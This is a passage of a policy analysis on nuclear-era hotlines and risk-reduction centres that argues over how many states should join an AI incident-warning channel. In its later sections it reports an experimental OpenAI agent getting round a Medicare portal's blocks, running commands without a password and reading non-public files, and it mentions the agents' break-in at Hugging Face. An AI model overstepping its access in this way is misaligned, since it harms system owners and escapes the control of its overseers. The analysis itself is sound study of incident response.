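Even in the best-known success of a two-party hotline, neither leader could verify what was happening in Syria without information from states that were not on the line. Kosygin, who was in constant contact with Damascus, answered that Johnson's information "is not borne out". Johnson could not reach the Syrian government and depended on Israel's word. Documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* record that a senior American diplomat told Israel's ambassador that the assurance had better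 be true, or American credibility with the Russians would suffer. Thompson recalled that tension eased after televised UN Security Council proceedings showed that Israel had accepted the UN's ceasefire arrangements.

Historians disagree about whether the hotline reduced the danger on 10 June 1967. Miller argues that it intensified the crisis at a critical moment. Desmond Ball, an Australian defence scholar, thought the exchange may have prevented a confrontation. Ball's reading seems more plausible, because Moscow could have sent its threat some other way, and the hotline let Johnson answer within the hour. But the crisis also eased because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

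### Using the line to apply pressure

Later presidents used the hotline more bluntly. In December 1971, India was winning a war against Pakistan, and President Richard Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to restrain India, its partner. Nixon warned in *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* that "time is of the essence to avoid consequences neither of us want". His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, helped draft the message and later wrote that it was meant to keep up the pressure. In a passage of his memoirs printed in *Time*, Kissinger added that the hotline was slower than the Soviet embassy's link to Moscow, but using it conveyed urgency.

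Moscow sent a short holding reply the next morning (State Department, *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, 1971). A day later, according to a State Department chronology, the Soviet government passed on firm assurances that India did not plan to seize territory in West Pakistan. The hotline message may have helped produce those assurances, but Nixon was also pressing the Soviet Union by letter and through its diplomats in Washington, so nobody can tell how much the hotline message contributed.

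President Jimmy Carter's use of the hotline achieved less. On 28 December 1979 he used it to demand that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev's answer arrived early the next day, UPI (1979) reported. Carter later described his message as the toughest of his presidency. In the approved reply, preserved in a Soviet Politburo record (1979), Brezhnev wrote that it was impossible to agree "in any way" with Carter's assessment. Soviet troops stayed for nine years. The equipment worked, but there was no misunderstanding to clear up, because Carter understood what the Soviet Union was doing and objected to it.

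### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

A hotline that leaders use once every few years does little about dangerous events that never reach them. In 1983 a working group led by US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres in Washington and Moscow that would watch around the clock for anything that might lead to a nuclear incident. Their case grew stronger that autumn, when Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and Soviet officials misread a NATO exercise as possible preparation for a nuclear strike. The leaders are not known to have used their hotline to clear up the confusion over the exercise.

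The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers on 15 September 1987, and the Centers opened on 1 April 1988, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States put its Center in the State Department, and the Soviet Union put its own in the defence ministry. Senators Nunn and Warner had wanted officials to discuss nuclear doctrine and manage incidents together, but the Centers mainly exchanged notices that arms control treaties required, such as warnings of missile launches. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite American intelligence reports that the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting the Centers to nuclear matters.

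The centers' daily work is routine by design. According to an archived description from the American center, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC), it runs three eight-hour shifts a day, has written procedures for each kind of message, and must by treaty always keep a Russian-speaking officer on duty. The two sides test the line every two hours. According to a White House statement held by the American Presidency Project, the original plan also provided for "good will" notifications beyond those that treaties required, and for a meeting at least once a year to keep the system running smoothly.

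The Centers handle far more messages than the leaders' line. In its first year, the American Center exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Centers exchanged 2,073 notifications under New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, about as many as in earlier years. Officials have in effect approved these notices in advance, so staff can send and receive them without asking a minister each time. The American Center later began handling messages for agreements with many members as well.

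The attacks of 11 September 2001 showed the value of this routine. The United States raised the alert level of its forces and wanted Russia to know that it was not preparing to attack. The military link to Moscow was down because a hijacked plane had hit the Pentagon, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent a message through the Center saying the alert "is not directed at Russia". Time described the Center's connection as the only line to Moscow still working. President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush that day and offer help, so he may not have suspected an attack even without the message.

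Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket and Russia's early-warning system picked it up. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry beforehand, but the notice never reached the crews watching the radar. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases they would use to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian Center would have reached the right people. That is likely, since the Center was part of the defence ministry, but Norway was not a party to the agreement that created it.

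The Centers have also kept working while relations between the United States and Russia were very bad. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and the United States went on sending notices under it voluntarily until June. Test messages and launch notifications continued. Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*, found the American Center still working around the clock. But the Centers were not designed to handle deliberate nuclear threats, and they could do nothing about those Russia made during the war in Ukraine.

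### Washington and Beijing

American officials considered proposing a hotline to China as early as March 1971. One memorandum cited by Miller predicted that Beijing could easily accept it without attaching political conditions, but the two countries did not set up a leaders' line until 1998. Its first serious test came after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, when President Bill Clinton wanted to apologise to President Jiang Zemin, but Jiang did not take his call for about a week.

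In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. American officials again struggled to get through. Armitage, who sent the message to Moscow five months later, complained that it was "sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone". The silence made the crisis more worrying, but the two governments eventually settled it through ordinary diplomacy.

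The Defense Telephone Link of 2008 required 48 hours' notice, so it was of little use in a sudden emergency. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled maritime safety meetings with the United States, as well as talks between senior commanders and between defence officials. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China's defence ministry later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

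That explanation suggests that technology was not the main problem. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, said that hotlines to China had "just rung, kind of endlessly in empty rooms". But in 2023 somebody received the request and refused it. A government may stay silent to show anger, or because no official dares to speak before the leadership has decided what to say. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think China's government is not used to routine communication without constant supervision from above, but they note that China and Russia have agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. Beijing can evidently accept regular technical exchanges with another nuclear power when it sees a reason to.

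A call between the American and Chinese militaries in October 2020 went better. Shortly before the US presidential election, American intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared an imminent American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to reassure him. Milley told the Senate the following year that President Trump had not intended to attack and that the defence secretary had directed him to tell the Chinese so. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa report in *Peril* (2021) that Milley reminded Li that they had known each other for five years. No conflict followed, but the public record does not show how alarmed China's leaders were or whether the call changed their minds.

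### India and Pakistan, and the two Koreas

India and Pakistan have hotlines between their foreign ministries and between their directors of military operations, but their political leaders have been less willing to talk. During the 2019 crisis, the Indian prime minister did not take a call from his Pakistani counterpart. *Global Nuclear (Back-Up) Hotline* (2021), which proposes a line among all nine nuclear-armed states, blames domestic politics and treats the case as evidence that a working line can still be redundant. India reportedly did not use a hotline to explain when it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022. Yet on 10 May 2025, after four days of fighting, the two directors of military operations agreed by telephone to stop firing that afternoon. The United States had also been mediating, so the call may have been how the two sides settled the fight rather than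 why it ended.

North and South Korea first set up a hotline in 1971. Officials use it every day for routine business when it is open, but it often closes when relations worsen, which is when the two sides most need it. North Korea stopped answering the regular calls in April 2023. Daily use keeps a hotline in working order, but it also means a government can visibly show its anger by no longer answering.

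### Why the effect is hard to measure

No government has published a full list of the times it used a hotline. Historians can study the 1967 messages closely because officials released them, but other exchanges may have gone much better or much worse. In one often repeated success story, the Soviet Union used the hotline in December 1984 to explain that a missile heading towards West Germany had gone astray. The story seems to rest largely on a British tabloid.

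Even complete records wouldn't show whether hotlines worked, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Nuclear powers have had few serious crises, and each differed in many ways. Countries whose relations are improving may also be more likely both to set up a hotline and to settle their disputes, so hotlines could accompany peaceful outcomes without causing them. Researchers could learn something by simulating crises and giving a hotline to randomly chosen teams, but the players wouldn't face the fear and political pressure of a real emergency.

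Message counts are easier to obtain, but they mostly measure activity. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that the thousands of notifications do not show that nuclear risk has fallen, even though Gottemoeller negotiated New START for the United States and believes strongly in the Centers. They suggest measuring how quickly staff translate messages and pass them to other agencies. This would be a good test of whether a channel works as a service, but not of what leaders do with the information.

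### Is a hotline worth having anyway?

Miller, drawing on the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that a hotline is a sensible precaution. It can help leaders prevent, limit or end a war, and setting up a hotline shows that both sides take the risk of an accident seriously. Schelling's main point was that leaders in a crisis may have no quick way to talk unless somebody has arranged one beforehand.

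A simple calculation shows why the argument is attractive. If the chance of a nuclear war between two states is 1 per cent a year, such a war would kill 100 million people, and a hotline reduces that chance by a thousandth, then the hotline would save an average of 1,000 lives a year (0.01 × 0.001 × 100 million). These figures are invented, but almost any plausible ones would justify the cost of some equipment and a few dozen staff.

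The same calculation can also count against hotlines. If a hotline raised the chance of war by one part in a thousand, the result would be 1,000 deaths a year. A hotline could raise the risk if it led leaders to act too quickly, believe a lie, or lose the vagueness that lets an opponent back down without embarrassment. Miller acknowledges all these dangers. He also cites evidence that the Washington-Moscow line might not survive a nuclear war, which undermines the claim that it could help to end one. Leaders today have many other ways to reach each other, so a new line adds less than the first one did in 1963.

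On balance, the record favours having a hotline, because the documented benefits came from information that was hard to convey quickly in any other way, while leaders can make threats through many other channels. But the case for an AI channel has to rest on preventing misreadings early, because Schelling's arguments about limiting and ending a nuclear war apply less well to a faulty AI agent. An AI channel would also need a backup that does not depend on the internet, since an incident could disable the networks its staff normally use.

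### When a line has helped

The clearest successes are Johnson's message about the Liberty and the American message to Moscow on 11 September 2001. In both cases a government was moving its forces for reasons unrelated to the other side, and it wanted the other side to know that. Milley's call may belong with them. Every time a line clearly helped, both sides wanted to avoid escalation, so the recipient had a reason to listen. The same would often be true after an accident involving AI. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by mistake, both governments would normally want to keep the matter small.

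The people at each end also need authority to act. Kosygin and Johnson could speak for their governments, and the staff of the Centers have standing instructions about what to send and to whom. Norway's notice of its rocket launch failed because the ministry that received it did not pass it on.

Familiar counterparts and regular use seem helpful but less essential. In 1967 Johnson and Kosygin had never met, and their line had never carried a serious message. But both had advisers who knew the other country well, with Thompson in the White House and his Soviet counterpart, the ambassador to Washington, in Moscow. The operators still got Kosygin's form of address wrong, the kind of mistake that regular messages would have exposed years earlier. Because of constant testing, American officials also knew in 2001 that they had a second working route to Moscow.

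Governments can provide for training, tests and standing authority when they design a channel, but they cannot guarantee that both sides will want to talk. If Chinese officials were only waiting for instructions in 1999 or 2001, better procedures might have helped, but such procedures would not have made China's defence minister take Austin's call in 2023.

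## Why start with two states or a few?

Elmgren and Koh would begin an AI incident channel with only the United States and China, because these two countries lead in the most advanced AI and because fewer parties are easier to coordinate and bring fewer competing political agendas. They would also leave room for others to join later, so they need to show only that starting with two members and growing will work better than starting with ten, or with every state that wants to join. Other arguments for starting small concern secrecy and the risk that a third power will interfere.

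### Where the most capable AI is

Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that there were "just two AI superpowers". They wrote that only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They compared the two countries with the United States and the Soviet Union, which competed bitterly but brought about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. They also thought AI was advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations, which favours a format where only two governments have to agree.

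American and Chinese companies still build the most capable systems, so the premise has held up. But the argument also assumes that incidents begin where those companies are, and many could begin elsewhere. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a criminal group downloads a Chinese open-weight model, runs it on rented servers in Ireland and attacks hospitals in Brazil. The Chinese developer cannot recall the copy and may never hear of the attack. Ireland's government is probably best placed to stop the attack, by getting the cloud company to shut down the servers, and Brazil's government most needs the warning, but a US-China channel includes neither of them.

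The argument is stronger for models that a company keeps on its own servers. When one of these misbehaves, as OpenAI's did in Australia's health data portal, the developer can usually stop it, and the developer's government is the natural one to warn others. A channel without the United States and China would miss most such incidents, which is a good reason to include both but doesn't justify excluding Australia.

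Kissinger and Allison treated a small group as a starting point. They proposed that formal negotiations begin among "countries with advanced AI programs", which could mean more than two, and expected the world eventually to need a global AI order with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Their proposal also concerned limits on dangerous AI. A state without advanced AI has little to limit, but it may still need warnings. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Jakarta Post, *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, Southeast Asia is about to run American and Chinese systems in its finance, logistics and public administration but has no seat in the talks.

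### Reaching agreement

Two governments can usually agree on a text faster than ten. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) report on a workshop that OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They argue that confidence-building measures can save time and money on bargaining because fewer parties are involved. They also say such measures can start small and grow into formal rules, which is especially useful when trust is low.

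If every state has a direct link to every other, the number of links grows much faster than the number of members. A group of *n* states needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, because each state connects to *n* − 1 others and each link joins two states. Two states need 1 link, five need 10, ten need 45, and the 193 members of the United Nations would need 18,528. Each link could require its own contacts, translators and ping tests.

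But these figures overstate the work. If all the members use one template and one set of rules, they negotiate only once, however many pairs there are. They can also send messages through a hub, a central office with one link to each member, so that 193 states need only 193 links. The political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, expect states to centralise more tasks as their numbers grow, partly for this reason. One of their examples is the International Coffee Organization, which gathered importing countries' reports on the coffee that exporters had shipped. However, the members must agree on who runs the hub, and they would all lose the channel at once if it failed.

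Rival agendas are a more serious obstacle. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined, complaining that it lacked "operational clarity" and did too little for national security, according to Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization also began without the United States. Governments would have much less to argue about in a channel for warnings than in a declaration on the future of AI, but one of them would probably try to bring the larger questions into it.

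Two members can also disagree about what to discuss. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans wanted to talk about extreme risks and the Chinese about export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks the United States should still refuse any deal that eases those controls in return for safety commitments.

*AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a reply to Kissinger and Allison in the Australian policy journal The Strategist, describes the same conflict. Washington would struggle to persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while using export controls to keep advanced AI from China. This is a strong objection to arms control between the two, but a weaker one to an incident channel, because China can receive a warning about a faulty agent without accepting the chip controls. Chinese negotiators could still demand a concession for taking part. Elmgren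 and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly equal risks, since neither would then gain by making the channel conditional on concessions. They see signs of this in the Trump administration's reaction to Mythos and in Xi's recent concern about "technological loss of control".

Two rivals can find it harder to agree than a larger group would. States often care about how much they gain compared with others, as Koremenos and colleagues explain, and between two rivals one side's relative gain is the other's loss. Relative gains matter less with more members, because a state that gains slightly less than one country may gain more than several others. A larger group also has more ways to compensate a member that does badly in one part of the deal.

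A small membership also doesn't prevent delays inside each government. Asia Society argues that divided bureaucracies can block cooperation even when leaders want it. Without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise the next step, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". Each new member adds a bureaucracy that may be slow, but the channel includes the two largest from the start.

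### Keeping messages secret

A government that reports an incident may reveal how a company's model works, which networks are weak or how its intelligence services learned of the incident. It has reason to withhold more when more governments receive the report.

To see how quickly the risk could grow, suppose that each member independently has a 2% chance of leaking a given message. A message that all *n* members see then stays secret with probability 0.98^*n*.

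| Members | Direct links | Links with a hub | Chance that a message stays secret, without a hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 96% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| 193 | 18,528 | 193 | 2% |

The 2% is invented, and the assumption that leaks are independent, made for convenience, may well be false. If spies could enter every member's system through the same software flaw, leaks would tend to happen together. In the extreme case, where either every member leaks or none does, the chance of secrecy is 98% at any size. But officials may grow careless when many others know the same secret, because nobody can trace a leak to them. The risk from each member would then rise with the size of the group, and large channels would be less likely to keep a secret than the table indicates.

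A hub that forwards everything to everyone adds one more place for a leak. With ten members and the same 2% risk at the hub, the chance of secrecy falls from 82% to 80%. A hub that forwards messages only to the states concerned reduces the risk. If only the sender, two recipients and the hub see a message, the chance of secrecy is 92%. However, if the hub keeps copies, a single break-in could expose all of them, so the risks to different messages would no longer be independent.

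The weakest part of the secrecy argument is that its arithmetic counts all leaks as equally harmful. American officials worry most about what China might learn from a warning, and China is already the other member. Adding Japan might make a leak to the press slightly more likely, but it would not create the main danger. Triolo's concern about sensitive information, which he raised with VOA, was also about a channel with only two members.

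Some warnings would also do no harm if they leaked, such as a list of infected software versions to block, and more sensitive details can go to fewer recipients. Shoker and colleagues list methods that other industries use when sharing information about incidents, including removing names, encrypting data, limiting access and relying on a trusted third party. They also point out that safety research is partly separate from performance research, so companies can often share safety research without revealing their work on performance. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to limit who receives the most sensitive details, but a much weaker reason to limit who receives an alert.

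### A third power's interference

Shoker and colleagues also warn that hotlines become more complicated in a world with three major military powers, because one of them may have an incentive to exploit crisis communication between the other two. They do not describe how, but a third power could, for example, use a Chinese model on servers in China to attack an American port, hoping that Washington would disbelieve Beijing's denial. If it were a member of the channel, it could also send a false alarm, study how quickly the others reply or learn which incidents frighten them.

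Keeping that power out would prevent only the abuses that require membership. It could still stage the attack on the port from outside, and the United States and China would then have no agreed way to ask it whether it was responsible. A member of a larger channel would also have more to lose than an outsider, because the others could expel it for lying and stop sending it warnings. That threat would deter a state only if it valued the warnings and expected to be caught. The danger of interference is a good reason to let two members talk privately, but a larger channel could allow that too.

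### Starting with a committed few

Political scientists have studied a more general form of this question, mostly for agreements that require states to do something costly, such as cutting tariffs or pollution. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) examines the standards for admitting states and the order and speed in which they join. It concludes that large organisations tend to achieve deeper cooperation, meaning that members change their behaviour more, if they started small than if they started with many members.

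In a hypothetical example, five states are negotiating a deadline for reporting serious AI incidents to one another. Two would accept a one-day deadline, the third would accept two days, the fourth seven and the fifth fourteen. If all five must agree at the start, they get a fourteen-day deadline. If the three keenest states begin alone, they get a two-day deadline, and the other two can join when they are ready to meet it. The existing members can refuse to loosen the rule for a newcomer. Gilligan (2004) illustrates the same reasoning with the six countries that signed the Treaty of Rome, the founding agreement of what became the European Union. Less enthusiastic states would never have agreed to such deep cooperation.

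International trade provides some evidence for this trade-off. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* estimates how much membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), increased trade. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Both GATT and the WTO had their largest effect when they had the fewest members, and the effect eventually became statistically insignificant. This fits the theory, although later members may simply have had less to gain.

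Gilligan argued that the trade-off depends on every member accepting the same obligation, and disappears if an agreement can set different levels for different states. In the example, the five could sign one agreement with deadlines of one, one, two, seven and fourteen days. The most reluctant member would not slow the others' reporting, and they would at least hear from it within fourteen days. Different obligations suit warnings particularly well, because a prompt warning from one state is useful even if another state's warnings are slow.

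Another difficulty in using this theory to defend a US-China channel is that Downs and colleagues would start with the states most committed to cooperation, while Elmgren and Koh start with the two most capable. These are not obviously the same states. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune that criticizes the two-power format, reports that 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed a call in September 2026 for governments to report serious AI incidents to one another. The signatories included leaders from Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but neither the United States nor China signed. A group chosen for its commitment might therefore look more like these signatories, who would be willing to report incidents but whose countries have few of the companies that cause them.

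### When restricting membership helps

Koremenos and colleagues ask what problem the members are trying to solve. They offer three conjectures about membership, each of which holds everything else constant:

- Membership should be more restricted when states have stronger incentives to cheat.
- It should be more restricted when states are unsure what others really want, because a demanding entry requirement can separate states that intend to cooperate from those that do not.
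- It should be more inclusive when states disagree about how to divide the benefits, because numbers soften the zero-sum rivalry of a pair.

Suppose a state gains *R* in each period when everyone cooperates, *T* in the period when it cheats, and *P* in every later period because cooperation has collapsed. If it values each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, it has no incentive to cheat as long as *d* is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, *d* must be at least 0.5. Many states might meet that threshold, but each additional member is another that might not. If one member of a shared treaty cheats, the others may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it.

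A channel for warnings usually requires less of its members. If concealing a minor incident is worth 3.2 instead of 5, because it only avoids some embarrassment, the threshold falls to about 0.09. If one member keeps quiet, the others also don't need to stop warning each other. Such a channel resembles an agreement on technical standards, where everyone gains from wider participation and Koremenos and colleagues expect membership to be inclusive.

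A government might be much more tempted to hide a serious incident, such as the theft of a leading company's best model. If concealment has a payoff of 6, the threshold rises to 0.6. The formula also assumes that the others eventually find out, but with a voluntary channel they may not. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that are free to send and commit nobody to anything. Such messages can still help when the sender and receiver want roughly the same outcome, as after an accident, but they are less reliable when the sender gains from being misunderstood. Koremenos and colleagues note that states may benefit from pooling information and still have private reasons not to share it fully or honestly. The number of members has little effect on those reasons.

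The entry requirement matters more than the number of members. If joining requires nothing of a state, its decision to join is little evidence that it will be honest. Joining would be better evidence if each member had to staff a desk around the clock and require its own companies to report incidents. But that rule would be a poor reason to limit the channel to the United States and China, since neither clearly meets the reporting condition yet.

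### Separate deals or one agreement

Thompson and Verdier (2014), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, consider a different problem, in which a founder pays other states to join a costly agreement. The founder can offer everyone the same treaty, which takes little negotiation but must be generous enough to attract the most reluctant state. States that would have joined for less then receive an excess, which Thompson and Verdier call the member surplus. Alternatively, the founder can pay each state exactly what it needs to join, but must then negotiate many separate deals.

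Suppose four states would join for payments of 1, 2, 3 and 10. A single treaty must pay all of them 10, or 40 altogether, while separate deals cost only 16 in payments. The founder could also offer the first three a treaty worth 3 each and make a separate deal with the fourth, for 19 in payments. The cheapest choice depends on the cost of negotiating each deal:

| Cost of negotiating each deal | One treaty | Four separate deals | Treaty for three, deal with the fourth |
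|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 20 | 21 |
| 5 | 45 | 36 | 29 |
| 25 | 65 | 116 | 69 |

The founder may also leave the fourth state out if the burden of including it outweighs the benefit. Thompson and Verdier find roughly this pattern in practice. Investment treaties are familiar and easy to negotiate, but their importance varies widely between countries, and states have signed more than 2,700 bilateral ones. Human rights agreements are mostly multilateral, while trade and climate agreements combine common rules with special terms. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* similarly treats bilateral deals as an efficient part of a multilateral arrangement, in which the superpowers used threats and bribes to discourage other states from building nuclear weapons.

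An AI incident channel differs from this model. Thompson and Verdier assume that a state which accepts the founder's offer keeps its promise, but Elmgren and Koh's channel would have no enforceable promises. The reluctant states are also different. The United States and China have the most to lose by reporting, because their companies would cause most of the reportable incidents. Singapore or Kenya would mostly receive warnings and would probably join without payment, so dealing with the other states one at a time would save little member surplus.

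If talks among many states were slow and difficult, the theory would favour a single multilateral agreement over a long series of bilateral ones. If a simple contact channel were easy to negotiate in any format, both costs in the theory would be low, and Thompson and Verdier expect factors outside their model to decide the format. The theory gives little support to stopping at two states in either case.

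### If the channel does more later

The theory supports a small start more strongly if governments expect the channel to take on demanding duties. They might later add binding deadlines, an obligation to share technical evidence or the advance notice of large training runs that Ruhl suggested. If every member had to consent, a state that joined only to receive warnings could block the new rules or insist on weaker ones. Two founders could write the demanding rules first and admit others on those terms, as Downs and colleagues recommend. However, the United States and China have not yet published even a definition of an incident, and they might prefer weaker rules than many of the states they left out.

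The workshop participants' distinction between hotlines and incident sharing fits this evidence better than a single rule about size. They discussed hotlines as links between competing states, but Shoker and colleagues thought that sharing information about incidents might need a multilateral body to collect reports, similar to the computer emergency response teams that handle cyberattacks.

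## Why include many states from the start?

The simplest reason to include many states is that an AI company in one country can cause harm in any other, but only two governments can exchange warnings through a two-party channel. A serious crisis could also involve several powers at once. A two-party channel may stop working when relations between its members deteriorate, and governments left outside may distrust it or build their own.

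### The Medicare breach

The best-documented case of harm to a state outside the US-China channel is the breach in Australia. In June 2026 OpenAI was running an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), its task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read non-public files and wrote a small test file.

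The direct harm was slight because the portal holds national totals on health care use and no individual medical histories. Still, Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, reported that the breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, warned that the agent might have affected three other government health sites.

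Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it while searching the records of billions of past runs, a review it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a security flaw and reported the email to the government's cyber security centre. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear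 until nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Albanese told the public on 24 September.

OpenAI said it spent the month between finding the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. But at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and said OpenAI had learnt that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

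### Would a government channel have helped Australia?

A channel between governments could have removed only a small part of the delay by itself:

| Stage | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it (19 June to 12 August) | 54 days | Better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia |
| From the record to the email (12 August to 10 September) | 29 days | A legal duty to report |
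| From the email to the prime minister's office (10 to 19 September) | 9 days | A staffed point of contact |

The last stage took up about a tenth of the 92 days. Even in that stage, a US warning would have helped only if OpenAI had also told the US government. There is no public evidence of whether the US government knew before the Australian government did.

The two governments also had good links already. Australia and the United States belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada and New Zealand. On 22 June, three days after the breach, the Australian Signals Directorate announced a joint warning from the five countries' cyber agencies that AI was rapidly increasing the scale and speed of cyber threats (*Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). So the agencies were discussing this danger while the breach in one member's system went unnoticed. If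 American officials knew about the breach before September, these links failed and Australia has a strong case for a formal channel. If they did not know, they would have had nothing to report through one.

A channel would have been more useful alongside a reporting duty. If OpenAI had been required to tell the US government within 72 hours of 12 August, and American officials had passed the news on at once, senior Australian officials would have heard by 15 August, 35 days earlier than they did. With a 15-day limit, they would have heard 23 days earlier than they did.

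Australia has chosen a more direct remedy. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the findings behind them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations. One is that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. Another is that it explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing limits on how officials may use what companies tell them about cyberattacks. Albanese also announced a new regulator with power to impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that, for now, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such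 breaches. However, OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law.

Under such a law, OpenAI would report directly to the Australian government, and no other government would need to relay the information. That should work reasonably well for Australia, which is a rich market and can threaten large fines, but less well for a small country that AI companies could safely ignore. Direct reporting also works only if the company knows whom it has harmed. The developer in the hospital example might not, so somebody would have to warn many governments at once.

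A channel with many members might have helped Australia much earlier. OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in in July. If the US government had then sent every member the technical signs of activity by OpenAI's agents, Services Australia could have searched its logs that month. This assumes that OpenAI already had such signs and would have shared them, and that they resembled what the agent had done to the Medicare portal in June. But a broad alert can reach victims that nobody has identified yet, including those in countries like Australia that a channel between only the US and China would leave out.

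The US-China channel might not have carried a message about the Medicare breach, because the trigger that Paul Triolo described to VOA covers unauthorised access "in either country" and the Medicare portal was in neither. The channel could therefore work as its founders intended while other governments learned of breaches from emails to a public inbox. Australia's experience is good evidence that states other than the US and China need warnings, but weaker evidence that they need to be full members, because most of what went wrong happened inside one company and one government agency.

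### When a crisis involves more than two powers

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how quickly an incident can involve other countries. According to Open Forum's *Running amok*, Hugging Face at first thought that an AI lab, presumably a Chinese one, had attacked it deliberately. In fact, OpenAI's agents had broken in. Xiao, a Chinese scholar at Tsinghua University, adds that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain them. If the victim had been an Indian electricity company, India's government might have suspected China. American and Chinese officials could have reassured each other within the hour over their new channel without telling India, which has nuclear weapons and a disputed border with China, that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

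Nuclear specialists have worried about crises involving several states for longer. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, conceived CATALINK at meetings at Stanford University in 2019. It would be a hotline for the leaders of all nine nuclear-armed states. The institute's *About CATALINK* points out that some of those states have no direct line to one another and that no hotline connects more than two of them. CATALINK's designers argue that a real nuclear crisis would probably involve several nuclear powers at once, which two-party lines cannot handle. The institute's *The CATALINK Brief* also criticises existing hotlines for performing inconsistently, and governments for weakening the idea of a hotline by applying the name to unencrypted links.

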